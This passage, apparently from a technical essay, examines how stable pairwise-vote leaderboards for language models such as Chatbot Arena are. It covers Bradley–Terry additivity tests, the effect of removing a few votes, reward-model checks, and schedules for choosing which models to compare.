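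If 80% of the votes compare A with B, about 80% of the votes in every resample do too, so each refit weights the pairs in about the same way and gives similar ratings. If the other 20% are split evenly between A–C and B–C, the interval centres on a 21-point lead for A, although sampling all three pairs equally puts B 51 points ahead.

The analyst can bootstrap by resampling whole pairs of models instead of single votes, so that all the votes on a pair might appear twice in one resample and not at all in the next. If the resulting intervals are much wider than those from resampling single votes, the scores depend on which pairs were compared. This works best when each model has been compared with many others, because a resample of a sparse comparison graph can easily split into disconnected groups.

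### Refitting under several pair distributions

A more direct test is to choose several target distributions of pairs, reweight the votes to match each one, and report every model's best and worst rank. One fit could use the votes as cast, another could weight all compared pairs equally, and a third could count only pairs of models within 200 points of each other. The publisher should choose these distributions before seeing the ranks, so that the results can't influence the choice.

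The scores will change a little even if additivity holds, because each set of weights emphasizes different random errors. To estimate this change, the analyst can simulate votes from the fitted Bradley–Terry model, keeping the number of votes on each pair the same as in the real data, and reweight them in the same way. In the earlier example of 8,000 votes, 75% of them on A and B, A led by 16 points with the votes as cast and trailed by 51 with equal weighting, a change of 67 points. In simulated votes, the two fits would typically differ by about 4 points.

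If the ranking changes far more than it did in the simulations, additivity fails and the order depends on the target distribution, so the reader has to decide which target matters. A stable order is reassuring only for the pairs that were compared, because reweighting can't add results for the others.

### Removing one opponent at a time

One test is to delete all of one model's battles, refit the other models' scores, and repeat for every model. If additivity holds, removing an opponent makes the other scores less precise but does not shift them systematically.

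The standard errors show how large a change chance could produce. If a lead has a standard error of 6 points with all the data and 7 points without one opponent, the typical change due to chance is √(7² − 6²) = 3.6 points. A drop from 20 points to 5 is about four times that, so the lead probably depended on results against that opponent.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) applied this kind of test to seven sets of comparisons, using an approximation to avoid a full refit for each removal. They report that removing an influential model can reorder much of a ranking, and connect this to the retirement of models on Arena. But the reordering alone doesn't show that additivity fails, because models with similar scores can also swap places when the fit loses many votes.

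### Comparing observed and predicted win rates

The analyst can see where a fit goes wrong by listing each model's observed and predicted win rates against each opponent. In this invented example, model K has 1,000 battles against each of four opponents.

| K's lead over the opponent | Predicted | Observed | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 90.9% | 88.4% | −2.5 | −2.8 |
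| 200 points | 76.0% | 76.5% | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 0 points | 50.0% | 51.0% | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| −100 points | 36.0% | 37.0% | +1.0 | +0.7 |

The differences add up to zero, as the balance condition requires. K does worse than predicted against its weakest opponent, so more battles against that opponent would lower K's score. One such result is weak evidence on a large leaderboard, because about 23 of every 500 pairs would differ from the prediction by more than two standard errors by chance.

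The next step is to group all models' pairs by score difference. If most favourites with a 400-point lead win less often than predicted, the formula's win curve is probably wrong. If only K does, the cause is more likely to be something about K or this opponent.

Learning the curve from the data, as Yamasaki proposes, can help confirm the first explanation. If the usual curve is the problem, the learned one should also predict new results better. Yamasaki's method improved predictions on football and baseball data, which covered few teams, when there was little training data. It helped over a wider range of training sizes on tennis data, which covered many more players. Yamasaki suggests that the usual curve may not suit tennis, but notes that this is hard to verify with real results.

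### Predicting pairs left out of the fit

Many analysts test a ranking by hiding a random 10% of votes and predicting them from the rest. This mostly checks predictions for the existing mix of pairs, because the remaining 90% include votes on nearly all the same pairs. A stricter test is to hide every vote on one pair and predict its win rate from votes on the other pairs.

Suppose the other pairs put model i 60 points ahead of model j, with a standard error of 8 points, while the 1,000 hidden votes put it only 20 points ahead, with a standard error of 11. The two estimates come from separate votes, so their difference of 40 points has a standard error of √(8² + 11²) = 13.6 points. A difference almost three times its standard error suggests that indirect comparisons are misleading for this pair. Repeating the test for every pair shows how far off indirect comparisons usually are, and therefore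 how much to trust them for models that were never compared directly.

The test is impossible if no other chain of battles connects the two models, as in Tang and colleagues' five-player example.

### Measuring the cyclic part

The loops in a comparison graph let us test additivity for the whole ranking at once. In 2011, Jiang and co-authors introduced the Hodge decomposition to ranking. It splits the results into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they can't.

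The analyst first estimates the log-odds for each pair as ln((wins + ½)/(losses + ½)), adding the halves to keep the result finite if one side won every battle. The analyst then fits scores to these log-odds using the weighted least-squares method from the section on fitted orders. The cyclic share is the sum of the squared residuals divided by the sum of the squared log-odds, with each pair weighted by its number of votes in both sums.

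Jiang and co-authors' method, as *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* describes it, uses the share of wins minus the share of losses instead of log-odds. The choice matters because these differences don't add up across pairs of models, even when the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly true. If model A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400, each pair has a difference of 0.82, for a total of 1.64, but the difference between A and C is only 0.98.

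*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes how the decomposition divides the cyclic part further into curl, which comes from triangles of models that all met each other, and a harmonic part, which comes from inconsistencies that can't be resolved within triangles. The square of X, W, Y and S from the first section has no triangles, so its whole cyclic part is harmonic. The results against W and S put Y ahead of X by 0.35 and 0.20. The discrepancy around the loop is therefore 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.27, so chance could easily explain it. A check limited to triangles would miss even a large discrepancy here. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) explains that there is no harmonic part if every pair has met.

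The analyst then has to compare the cyclic share with the share in simulated votes, as Xing did for the Arena data. His 74 pairs contained 43 independent loops. He also calculated a statistic for the overall misfit, which was 70.6, compared with about 43 expected by chance (p = 0.007).

The cyclic share was still larger than random error would explain when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair from 100 to 50 or 200, with p-values of 0.046 and 0.008. But the excess was no longer significant when he counted ties as half wins and also included pairs with few votes. No single triangle stood out, so the test doesn't show which models to investigate.

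There can be a cyclic part without an actual cycle of wins, as A, B and C show. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, say that a cycle is likely when the cyclic part is significant and occurs when that part dominates.

A wrong win curve can also produce a cyclic part. In the earlier example with 5% random votes, the direct and indirect leads differed by about 140 points even though the models had a consistent order. If a learned curve removes most of the discrepancy, the original curve was the problem. Otherwise, the results for particular pairs don't fit any single scale.

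Fang and colleagues also mention tests for strong stochastic transitivity. These are useful when the cyclic part is real, because sampling all pairs equally still gives the right order if this weaker condition holds.

### Removing a handful of votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of sensitivity by looking for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first.

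Testing every possible set of votes is infeasible. There are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to remove 57 votes from 57,000, according to MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*. Huang and colleagues instead estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models, add up the largest effects, and remove those votes. They then refit the scores to confirm that the order changes. The search takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

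Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes changed which model ranked first. GPT-4-0125-preview had lost both comparisons, one to Vicuna-13b and one to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, and without them it rose from second place to first. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* lists the two winners as 43rd and 45th, although an appendix to the study it covers puts Vicuna-13b 22nd. The Decoder also says that GPT-4-0125-preview lost first place, but removing a model's losses can't lower its score.

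The table shows how many votes Huang and colleagues had to remove to change first place. The next column shows how many they had to remove to change which models share first place when overlapping intervals count as a tie. The last column shows the results of a similar search by Oyarhoseini and colleagues.

| Data | Votes or games | First place | Shared first place | First place, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
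|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 29 | 5 |
| Chatbot Arena, model as judge | 49,938 | 9 | 75 | 9 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 | 50 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 | – |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 | 179 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | – | 24 |

The two searches' results differ by a factor of ten on WebDev Arena. Each result is the size of the smallest set that search found, and a smaller set may exist. Votes can affect a ranking together even if none seems important alone, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the ranking is stable. The treatment of ties also affects the result. An earlier version of Huang and colleagues' study left out ties, and removing nine of 39,716 votes was then enough to change first place on Arena.

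Upset losses have the most influence on a score because the fit gives them a low probability. A model with a 400-point lead has a predicted win rate of 0.91, so a loss falls short of the prediction by 0.91, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equally strong model. If the opponents' scores stay fixed, removing a loss raises a model's score by about 173.7 × p/I Elo points, where p is its predicted chance of winning and I is the total information in its battles. For a model with 3,000 battles and an average information of 0.2 per battle, removing the upset loss adds about 0.26 points and removing the loss to an equal adds about 0.14.

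The study's printed formula multiplies these effects by an extra p(1 − p), which would make the upset count for less than the loss to an equal. This factor doesn't follow from the likelihood, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues' version omits it. Huang and colleagues' program probably omits it too, since the votes they found were upsets.

### What vote removal adds to an interval

An upset therefore counts less than twice as much as an ordinary loss. Two votes could change first place mainly because the two GPT-4 versions were almost tied. Huang and colleagues also removed a random 1% of the votes 100 times, and the leader changed in 23 trials. That rate implies a lead of only about 0.07 standard errors. Readers could already have seen from an ordinary confidence interval that the order was unreliable.

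Small percentages of removed votes can also sound more alarming than they are. With N votes between two nearly equal models, a lead of two standard errors means about 2√N more wins than losses. For a million votes, that is a difference of 2,000, so removing 2,000 of the leader's wins, or 0.2% of the votes, would erase a statistically significant lead.

Near-ties don't fully explain why so few removals can change a ranking. After Huang and colleagues took out all battles involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required 38 further removals, and after they took out those involving the second- to fifth-placed models, it required 63. Changing which models shared first place took 29 removals, even though that ranking already allows for random error. In Oyarhoseini and colleagues' tests, a stricter rule requiring the intervals to separate in the opposite order took about 13 times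 as many changes as swapping the scores alone.

Huang and colleagues attribute MT-Bench's greater stability to its expert voters and carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench's leader was also further ahead. In the version without ties, GPT-4 won 63% of its battles against the runner-up on MT-Bench, while Arena's leader won 55%. The NBA results are another reason to be cautious about their explanation, because first place depended on 17 of 109,892 games even though no careless voters were involved.

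The method adds to an interval mainly by listing specific votes to inspect. The two Arena votes concerned requests for help with a Python package and for ideas for C++ projects. GPT-5.1 judged GPT-4-0125-preview's answer clearly better in both cases. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the voters may have misclicked or not paid attention. They may have, but the method selects votes that fit badly, so it would find surprising ones even if every voter had been careful.

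The removal test also doesn't assume that votes are independent, whereas the usual confidence intervals do. If one visitor cast many similar votes, the intervals would be too narrow, but the test would still show whether those votes decided the order.

Huang and colleagues' vote-removal test does not show whether a ranking depends on the pair distribution, because they choose which votes to remove by their results, and removing a few barely changes how often each pair appears. A ranking could stay the same after thousands of votes are removed and still reverse when all pairs count equally.

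### Testing a reward model directly

A developer can check a reward model's ranking of responses against direct votes. The developer could sample four responses to each of 50 test prompts and collect 100 votes on each of the six pairs per prompt, or 30,000 votes in total. With 100 votes, a 60% majority on a pair would be two standard errors from an even split. The developer would then count how often the reward model ranks the less popular response in a pair higher.

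To test whether the training pairs caused the errors, the developer also needs a training set with labels on all six pairs per prompt. The developer would train one version of the reward model with equal weight on all pairs, and another with most of the weight on pairs of a good and a poor response. Training each version several times with different random seeds would show how often the order changes by chance. If the two versions disagree on many more pairs than repeated runs of the same version do, the order depends on the mix of training pairs.

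The direct votes can also help to explain such a result. If their log-odds don't add up around the loops, no set of scores with one number per response can match them all, so the reward model's scores are a compromise determined by the training mix. If the log-odds do add up, the reward model is probably generalising badly from the pairs it saw most.

The experiments by Shen and colleagues and by Melikidze and colleagues cover parts of this test. Their labels came mainly from consistent scorers, so they do not cover human votes that violate additivity. Xing proves that a reversal can occur but does not train a reward model to demonstrate one.

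*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes a preference model with separate reward and cyclic parts. If the cyclic part improved predictions on held-out pairs, that would be indirect evidence that a single reward isn't enough to model the preferences, but it wouldn't show how often responses swap ranks.

Recording how long labellers take could make the direct votes more informative. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time gave some information about the size of the difference, while a single choice gave almost none.

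When the vote between two responses is nearly even, long decision times might therefore suggest that the comparison is difficult, but they don't show whether the responses are equally good or one has a flaw that is hard to see. Judging angles is also much simpler than judging written answers, where a long response takes longer to read even when the choice is easy.

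## Designing which pairs to compare

The tests in the previous section work only after people have voted. A publisher can also limit the problem in advance through its choice of pairs, but it has conflicting aims. Comparing all pairs equally keeps every error fairly small and makes the scores depend less on additivity, but it uses many votes on pairs whose order is already obvious. Matching models of similar strength separates the leaders sooner. Using a single baseline opponent lets the publisher add a model with few comparisons. A site that relies on volunteers also has to show them good answers, or they will stop voting.

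### Five schedules for eight models

Suppose a publisher can run 2,800 battles among eight nearly equal models. The standard error of one model's lead over another is about 347 × √R Elo points, where R is the effective resistance between the two.

In a star design, each of seven models is compared only with the baseline, 400 times. Any two of these seven are linked through their two pairings with the baseline, so R = 1/400 + 1/400 = 0.005, and the standard error of their rating difference is 347 × √0.005 = 25 points.

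In a ring, each model is compared 350 times with each of its two neighbours. Two routes, each four pairs long, connect any two models on opposite sides. Each route has a resistance of 4/350, and two equal routes in parallel have half that, so R = 2/350 = 0.0057 and the standard error is 26 points.

The table also includes a chain, which is a ring with one link missing, and a cube, in which each corner is a model, compared with the three models joined to it by an edge.

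| Schedule | Pairs compared | Battles per pair | Largest standard error | Shift from the all-pairs result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 100 | 17 points | 0 |
| Cube | 12 | 233 | 21 points | 11 points |
| Star | 7 | 400 | 25 points | 20 points |
| Ring | 8 | 350 | 26 points | 20 points |
| Chain | 7 | 400 | 46 points | 39 points |

The last column shows how far the lead between the two most weakly linked models would typically differ from the all-pairs result if additivity failed and votes were unlimited. It assumes that each pair departs from additivity independently by about 15 points, the typical size estimated earlier from Xing's results. The typical difference is then 15 × √(r − 1/4) points, where r is the two models' effective resistance if each compared pair counts as a single wire. For the two ends of the chain, r is 7. Ten times as many battles would cut the standard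 errors by about two thirds but leave the last column unchanged.

The estimated rating difference between two models that were compared directly has a standard error of about 17 points in the star, the ring and the chain, the same as when all pairs are compared. For models that were not compared directly, the precision of the estimate depends on the design.

### Large pools

400 models form 79,800 pairs. If each model has 1,000 battles spread evenly over all opponents, each pair gets two or three battles, and any model's rating lead over another has a standard error of about 15.5 points.

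Suppose each model instead meets only ten opponents, drawn at random, 100 times each. This covers 2.5% of the pairs, but the standard error rises only to about 16.5 points. In a large random graph with k opponents per model, R is about (k − 1)/(k − 2) times its all-pairs value for most pairs. The increase is small because many short routes connect any two models. A model with ten opponents has about 90 others two steps away and most of the pool three steps away. With three opponents per model, the standard error is about 22 points, the same as for a star, while in a ring it would reach 155.

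*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this for pairs fixed in advance. With n models and N battles, the total squared error of the maximum likelihood scores is at most a constant times n/(λN), where λ is the spectral gap computed from each pair's share of the battles. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee a total squared error below a constant times n²/N, however the battles are divided among pairs.

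The gap is largest, at 2/(n − 1), when every pair gets an equal share of the comparisons. The upper and lower bounds then match up to a constant factor, so equal sampling is close to the best possible. The same holds for any type of schedule whose gap stays above a fixed fraction of this maximum as the pool grows. The gap is about 40% of the maximum when each model faces ten random opponents, but about 0.01% for a ring of 400 models.

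These results assume that the formula for win rates is correct. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that a connected graph is no longer enough if analysts assume only strong stochastic transitivity. If a fixed share of the models never meet each other, no method can recover the win rates, even with unlimited votes.

In a star design, every model is compared only with a single baseline. Suppose the stronger model in any pair wins 60% of battles, however large the difference in quality. Every model better than the baseline then beats it 60% of the time, so collecting more votes can't show which of them is best.

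A sparse random schedule has the same weakness. If each of 400 models has ten opponents, an analyst can always find at least 37 models that were never compared with each other, by repeatedly picking a model and setting aside its opponents. If pairs depart from additivity by 15 points, the typical shift from the all-pairs result is about 7 points. This is less than half the random error at 1,000 battles per model, but more than the random error at 10,000.

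### What optimal designs leave out

*Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs* (2012) translates several statistical criteria for the best schedule into properties of the comparison graph. A-optimality minimises the total effective resistance over all pairs, and therefore the average squared error of an estimated lead. D-optimality, which Shen and colleagues used to choose response pairs, maximises the number of spanning trees (sets of just enough battles to connect every model). A third criterion maximises the spectral gap.

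For eight equal models, comparing all pairs equally often is best by all three criteria, but the criteria disagree about the other shapes. The star and the chain have the same weighted number of spanning trees, 400⁷, so D-optimality rates them equally, although the largest standard error is 25 points in the star and 46 in the chain. The ring has a slightly lower total resistance than the star but half its spectral gap.

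When models differ in strength, an optimal design may drop some pairs entirely. *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) represents each pair's share of the battles as the weight of a line in a graph, so a pair with zero weight is never compared. If three models are evenly spaced, with more than about 184 Elo points between neighbours, a battle between the top and bottom models gives less than half as much information as one between neighbours. The D-optimal design then never pairs the top model with the bottom one.

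*The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) proves that when an optimal design uses the fewest pairs that can connect all models, those pairs form a chain. A chain has no loops, so a publisher who uses the optimal design for the Bradley-Terry formula may be unable to discover that the formula is wrong.

### The active sampling rule

Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS proposed a rule that updates the schedule as votes arrive. It draws each pair a with a probability proportional to

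√(v_a/n_a) − √(v_a/(n_a + 1))

where n_a is the number of votes on the pair so far and v_a is the estimated variance of its results. The expression measures how much one more vote would narrow the interval for the pair's win rate.

The rule mainly favours pairs with few votes. After the first few votes, the expression is about √v_a/(2n_a^1.5), so a pair with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to be drawn as one with 1,000. How close the two models are matters much less. If v_a is the variance of a single vote, a 50–50 pair is only 1.7 times as likely to be drawn as a 90–10 pair with the same number of votes, and in the long run it would get only about 23% more votes. Chiang and colleagues calculate v_a from votes weighted by inverse probability, which favours rarely drawn pairs even more.

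The rule for choosing pairs was tested on votes simulated from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to 213,576 real votes. To estimate win rates to a precision of 0.2, the rule needed 4,400 votes and random sampling needed 6,800. To estimate Bradley–Terry scores to a precision of 0.3, the rule needed 16,400 and random sampling needed 17,200. The rule therefore needed about 35% fewer votes for win rates, but under 5% fewer for the scores that a leaderboard publishes. Because the simulated votes satisfied additivity exactly, the test couldn't show any benefit from covering more pairs.

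The 2024 paper calls the rule "our sampling rule", but also says that the site had been concentrating votes on models of similar strength and that the adaptive method came later. Singh and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had "not seen evidence of its deployment". Arena's later policies describe sampling probabilities for individual models rather than pairs, so the site probably does not use the rule in its published form.

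Singh and colleagues want Arena to adopt this sampling rule, partly because some companies' models appeared far more often than others. The rule would even out vote totals over time, but some models would still appear more often than others on a given day. Suppose 40 established models have 1,000 votes on every pair, and a new model has 100 votes against each of them. The new model would take part in about 62% of battles. At 200 votes per opponent, it would still take part in 36%, slightly more than the 34% daily peak that the audit criticised.

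### Matching models of similar strength

Many evaluations instead use the Swiss system from chess, which pairs competitors with similar records. *SABER-Math* (2026) describes a version for 150 documents. The first round pairs documents at random. Each later round starts with the document that has the fewest wins and pairs it with the one closest in wins that it has not yet met. As the rounds go on, some documents may have no eligible opponent and sit out.

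Pairing models of similar strength saves votes because close contests are more informative. Suppose 40 models are spaced 20 points apart. If the top model meets all the others equally often, its battles provide an average information of about 0.11. If it meets only the five closest models, the average is 0.24, so it needs fewer than half as many battles for the same precision. *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks language models on therapeutic skill, reports that four Swiss rounds gave a ranking highly consistent with a full round robin at about twice the efficiency. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, Du, Huang and colleagues pair models with similar Elo scores for the same reason.

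Swiss pairing requires rough estimates of the models' strengths before it can match them. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) simulated different mixtures of random and Swiss rounds and found that an even split did best on average. In Xu and colleagues' Swiss-style schedule, models join one at a time, and each new model faces a number of opponents equal to the base-2 logarithm of the number already ranked, rounded up. For 20 models, this adds up to about 65 of the 190 possible pairs.

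Matching models of near-equal strength can also change their order. Under equal sampling, B leads A by 51 points and both are far ahead of C, so a rule that favours close pairs would move votes to A–B. Once that pair had more than 60% of the votes, A would overtake B, which it beats in direct comparison. This may be an improvement for a reader choosing between A and B. But B's strong results against C would count for less, and the schedule would have changed what the ranking measures without anyone deciding that it should.

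When only near-equal models are compared, chains of close contests are all that connect distant models, so their relative scores depend on additivity, the assumption that the gaps along a chain can be summed. This can be more accurate than comparing distant models directly. In the earlier example with 5% random votes, a true lead of 800 points came out as 579 in direct battles. Summing eight steps of 100 points would give about 758, because random votes distort close contests much less. Near-equal matching is therefore a good choice if the main problem is the shape of the win curve, but a poor one if models have strengths and weaknesses that show only against particular opponents.

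A publisher can reduce the risk by spreading battles among suitable opponents. *HumorRank* (2026), which ranks models on joke writing, prioritizes the pair with the fewest previous comparisons among near-equal opponents. It uses temporary scores only to choose pairs, then calculates the published ratings by fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to all results.

### When earlier results determine the next pair

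Adaptive schedules make confidence intervals harder to interpret. Suppose an analyst keeps comparing two equally good models and stops as soon as a 95% interval for the lead excludes zero. With a single check, the interval excludes zero 5% of the time. With ten evenly spaced checks, at least one interval excludes zero about 19% of the time.

Badithela and colleagues designed AnyRank, their method for ranking robot programs, to avoid this problem. The user sets a limit, such as 5%, on the chance of making any wrong decision. Ten programs form 45 pairs, so splitting that 5% evenly would allow each pair a risk of only 0.11%. When AnyRank settles one pair, it passes that pair's share of the risk to the others, which makes them easier to settle. Its tests remain valid no matter when the user stops, and it needed up to 50% fewer trials than other methods with similar guarantees.

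AnyRank ranks programs by their average scores, so if A's average is below B's and B's is below C's, A's must be below C's, and the method can skip comparing A with C. It can't simply be applied to votes between language models, because those votes can form cycles.

For votes, Chiang and colleagues' usual intervals are valid in the long run only if the sampling probabilities stay above a fixed floor and eventually stabilize. A site that changes its sampling rules every few months doesn't meet the second condition.

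### A minimum probability for every pair

Theory also gives a reason to set a minimum chance of being compared for every pair. Han and colleagues consider random schedules in which each pair has its own chance of being compared at least once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, all scores converge to their true values if the smallest of these chances, multiplied by the number of models n, grows faster than (ln n)². Above that minimum, the schedule can be as uneven as the publisher likes. The result doesn't apply if pairs are chosen in response to earlier votes or if additivity fails.

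Suppose a site with 40 active models draws 20% of its battles evenly from all 780 pairs and chooses the other 80% however it likes. Every pair then gets at least 256 of each million battles, enough to measure the gap between two equally strong models directly with a standard error of about 22 points. Analysts could also use these battles to test additivity. If the goal is to weight all pairs equally, no vote would need more than five times its normal weight, so reweighting would stay fairly stable.

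The rule's drawbacks are modest. Even if the evenly drawn battles gave no information about the leaders, losing 20% of the other votes would widen the leaders' intervals by only 12%. About 5% of all battles would pair two models from the bottom half of the ranking because of this rule, which limits the harm to visitors' experience.

Small evaluations can treat all pairs alike. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) ranked 23 chess engines by having each pair play two games, one with each colour, regardless of the standings. This is fair, but the resulting ratings are imprecise. With 506 games in total, the estimated rating difference between two equally strong engines has a standard error of about 72 points, or somewhat less if many games are drawn. The fit also adds half an imaginary draw to each pair, which makes up a fifth of the pair's weight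 and pulls the ratings closer together.

A larger evaluation can draw opponents at random instead and set a minimum number of battles for each model. If two equally strong models have 400 battles each, the standard error of the difference between their ratings is about 25 points, and halving it would take 1,600 battles each.

### Anchor models

A floor can apply only to models that are on the site at the same time. To connect models from different generations, a site needs anchor models, which it keeps in battles after newer models arrive.

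In the earlier example of two generations of four models, a single pair with 100 battles linked the generations, and most leads between them had a standard error of 42 points. Suppose the site instead keeps two of the older models until each has met all four newer ones 100 times. To keep the total at 2,800 battles, each pair within a generation gets 167 instead of 225. The standard error of the lead between a newer model and an older one that wasn't kept falls to 23 points. Between two newer models, it rises by less than half a point. Because eight pairs now link the generations, an unusual result in one pair can no longer shift every comparison between them.

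Good anchors vary in strength, so that each new model has some opponents near its own level, and they stay unchanged over time. Open-weight models work well as anchors because a site can keep running the same version for years, whereas a company may withdraw or alter a proprietary model. However, Singh and colleagues found that Arena had stopped regularly sampling most of its open-weight models.

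Fixing one model's score is also called anchoring, but it only sets the zero of the scale and does not connect the comparison graph.

A model added to a ranking late doesn't have to play every other model. *SWE-Duel* (2026) ranked ten coding agents in a round robin of 45 matches, then added Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played only half of the ten, chosen by active sampling. If all the agents were equally strong, the estimated differences in strength between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other agents would have standard errors 17% to 26% larger than those for differences among the original ten.

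### Retiring the bottom 30%

Singh and colleagues argue that retiring the lowest-scoring 30% of models in each licence group would treat the groups equally, keep strong open models visible and keep the comparison graph connected.

The rule is easier to check than Arena's criteria were at the time, but it would have changed the balance between the groups only slightly. Of the 38 models still active in the audit, about 24 were proprietary, 10 open-weight and 4 fully open-source. If Arena had removed the same share of each group, those counts would have been about 19, 13 and 6.

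This would probably help connect old and new models, since 70% of each group would remain after every round and could be compared with the next arrivals. But the remaining models would be the stronger ones, so links to the weaker end of the ranking would gradually disappear. Retiring models by score also selects on results. A model that scores too low by chance is more likely to be retired, and new votes can then no longer correct its score.

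Exempting a few anchors in each group would preserve links to weaker models. A site could also reduce a retired model's sampling rate to the floor instead of zero, if the model is still available. This would keep its score up to date as prompts change, but visitors would occasionally be shown a weak model.

### Recording and publishing the schedule

At the time of each battle, a site should record the probability with which it drew that pair, because correct reweighting depends on it. Frauen and colleagues' method also needs this probability for each prompt.

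The publisher should state the target distribution before collecting votes, since the best schedule depends on it. If the goal is an average of win rates, random error is smallest when each pair's number of battles is proportional to its weight in the target times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the win rate. With equal target weights, a 50–50 pair should get five battles for every three a 90–10 pair gets. If only the order of the top two models matters, every battle should be between them. Frauen and colleagues derive schedules that make the intervals for a chosen target as narrow as possible within a budget.

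Cost can also make the schedule uneven. In a strategy game between models described in *Age of LLM* (2026), a match cost $1.45 for GPT-5.5 and $0.10 for Grok 4.3, so cheaper models could play more matches within the budget. *Age of LLM* warns that points per match are not comparable between models with different opponents, and that a stable ranking would need at least 20 matches per pair. With 20 matches per pair in a pool of ten models, the difference between two equal models would still have a standard error of about 35 Elo points.

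Publishing the number of comparisons for each pair lets readers find such problems themselves. For example, *CHSM8* (2026), which introduces a chess-playing model, fits ratings to 64,746 games and states that the publicly available models never played each other, so only the chess engine Stockfish and the study's own models link them.

The published results also show that these links are unreliable. One of the study's models rated 111 points below the public model ChessLFM when both played Stockfish, yet it won 57.5% of their direct match, which corresponds to a lead of 53 points. The two estimates differ by 164 points, and with about 1,000 games per match, chance would rarely produce a gap above 40. The study warns that its intervals are too narrow for this reason and considers the ranking more reliable. But the order of two public models with similar ratings is also doubtful, because it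 depends entirely on their results against shared opponents.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish, for example every quarter, how often it samples each model and against which others. A table of wins, losses and ties for all 90,951 pairs of Arena's 427 models would be a small file and contain no prompts. Adding a date range for each pair would show which comparisons rest only on old votes. Unreleased models could appear under their code names to avoid revealing which company made them.
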